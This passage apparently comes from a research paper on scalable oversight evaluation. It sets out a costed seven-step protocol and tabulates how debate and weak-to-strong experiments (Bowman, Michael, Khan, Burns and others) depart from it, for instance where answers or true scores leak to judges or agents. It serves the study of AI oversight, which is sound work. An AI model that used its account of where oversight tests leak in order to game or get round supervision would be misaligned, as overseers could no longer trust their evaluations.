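The largest cost comes from the last step of the protocol. If each cycle needs a new task, five cycles cost more than $550,000 and use up five fields of expertise. It would make sense to develop methods cheaply, with models in place of participants or on tasks with existing answer keys, and use the full protocol only for methods that have already done well.

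### How published experiments compare

The next table compares some of the main experiments with the seven steps:

| Experiment | Closest to the protocol | Main departures |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Non-experts chose their own strategies | Participants saw each answer (step 2), and pilots used the same datasets (step 7) |
| Michael and colleagues | Judges saw one question per story | Judges saw the answer after each debate (step 2) |
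| Khan and colleagues | Judges got no feedback during the test | Earlier results changed the set-up (step 5), and judges trained on the same kind of question (step 7) |
| Burns and colleagues | Trained a ceiling model, and held out about half the tasks | True labels trained the supervisor (step 2) and guided development (step 6) |
| Wen and colleagues' automated researchers | Tested methods on new kinds of data | Agents received true scores throughout development (step 6) |
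| Zhou and colleagues | The expert only evaluated | The simulated user worked from the source of the scoring checklist (step 2) |

None of these experiments follows every step. Most of them had other aims, and some of the departures were deliberate.

Experiments with people tend to lack a measured ceiling for comparison. Michael and colleagues, for example, used an estimated upper bound of 92.5 percent, and judges of human debates scored 8.5 points below it. Neither this estimate nor Bowman and colleagues' answer keys can show how much of the remaining gap better oversight could have closed.

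Khan and colleagues' experiment would need relatively few changes to become stricter. A stricter version would train the judges on a different kind of question, fix the set-up before the first batch, and run the test on a task that nobody had used for debate. It would also add a group that only talks to the model and a group of experts who supervise a separate copy of the model.
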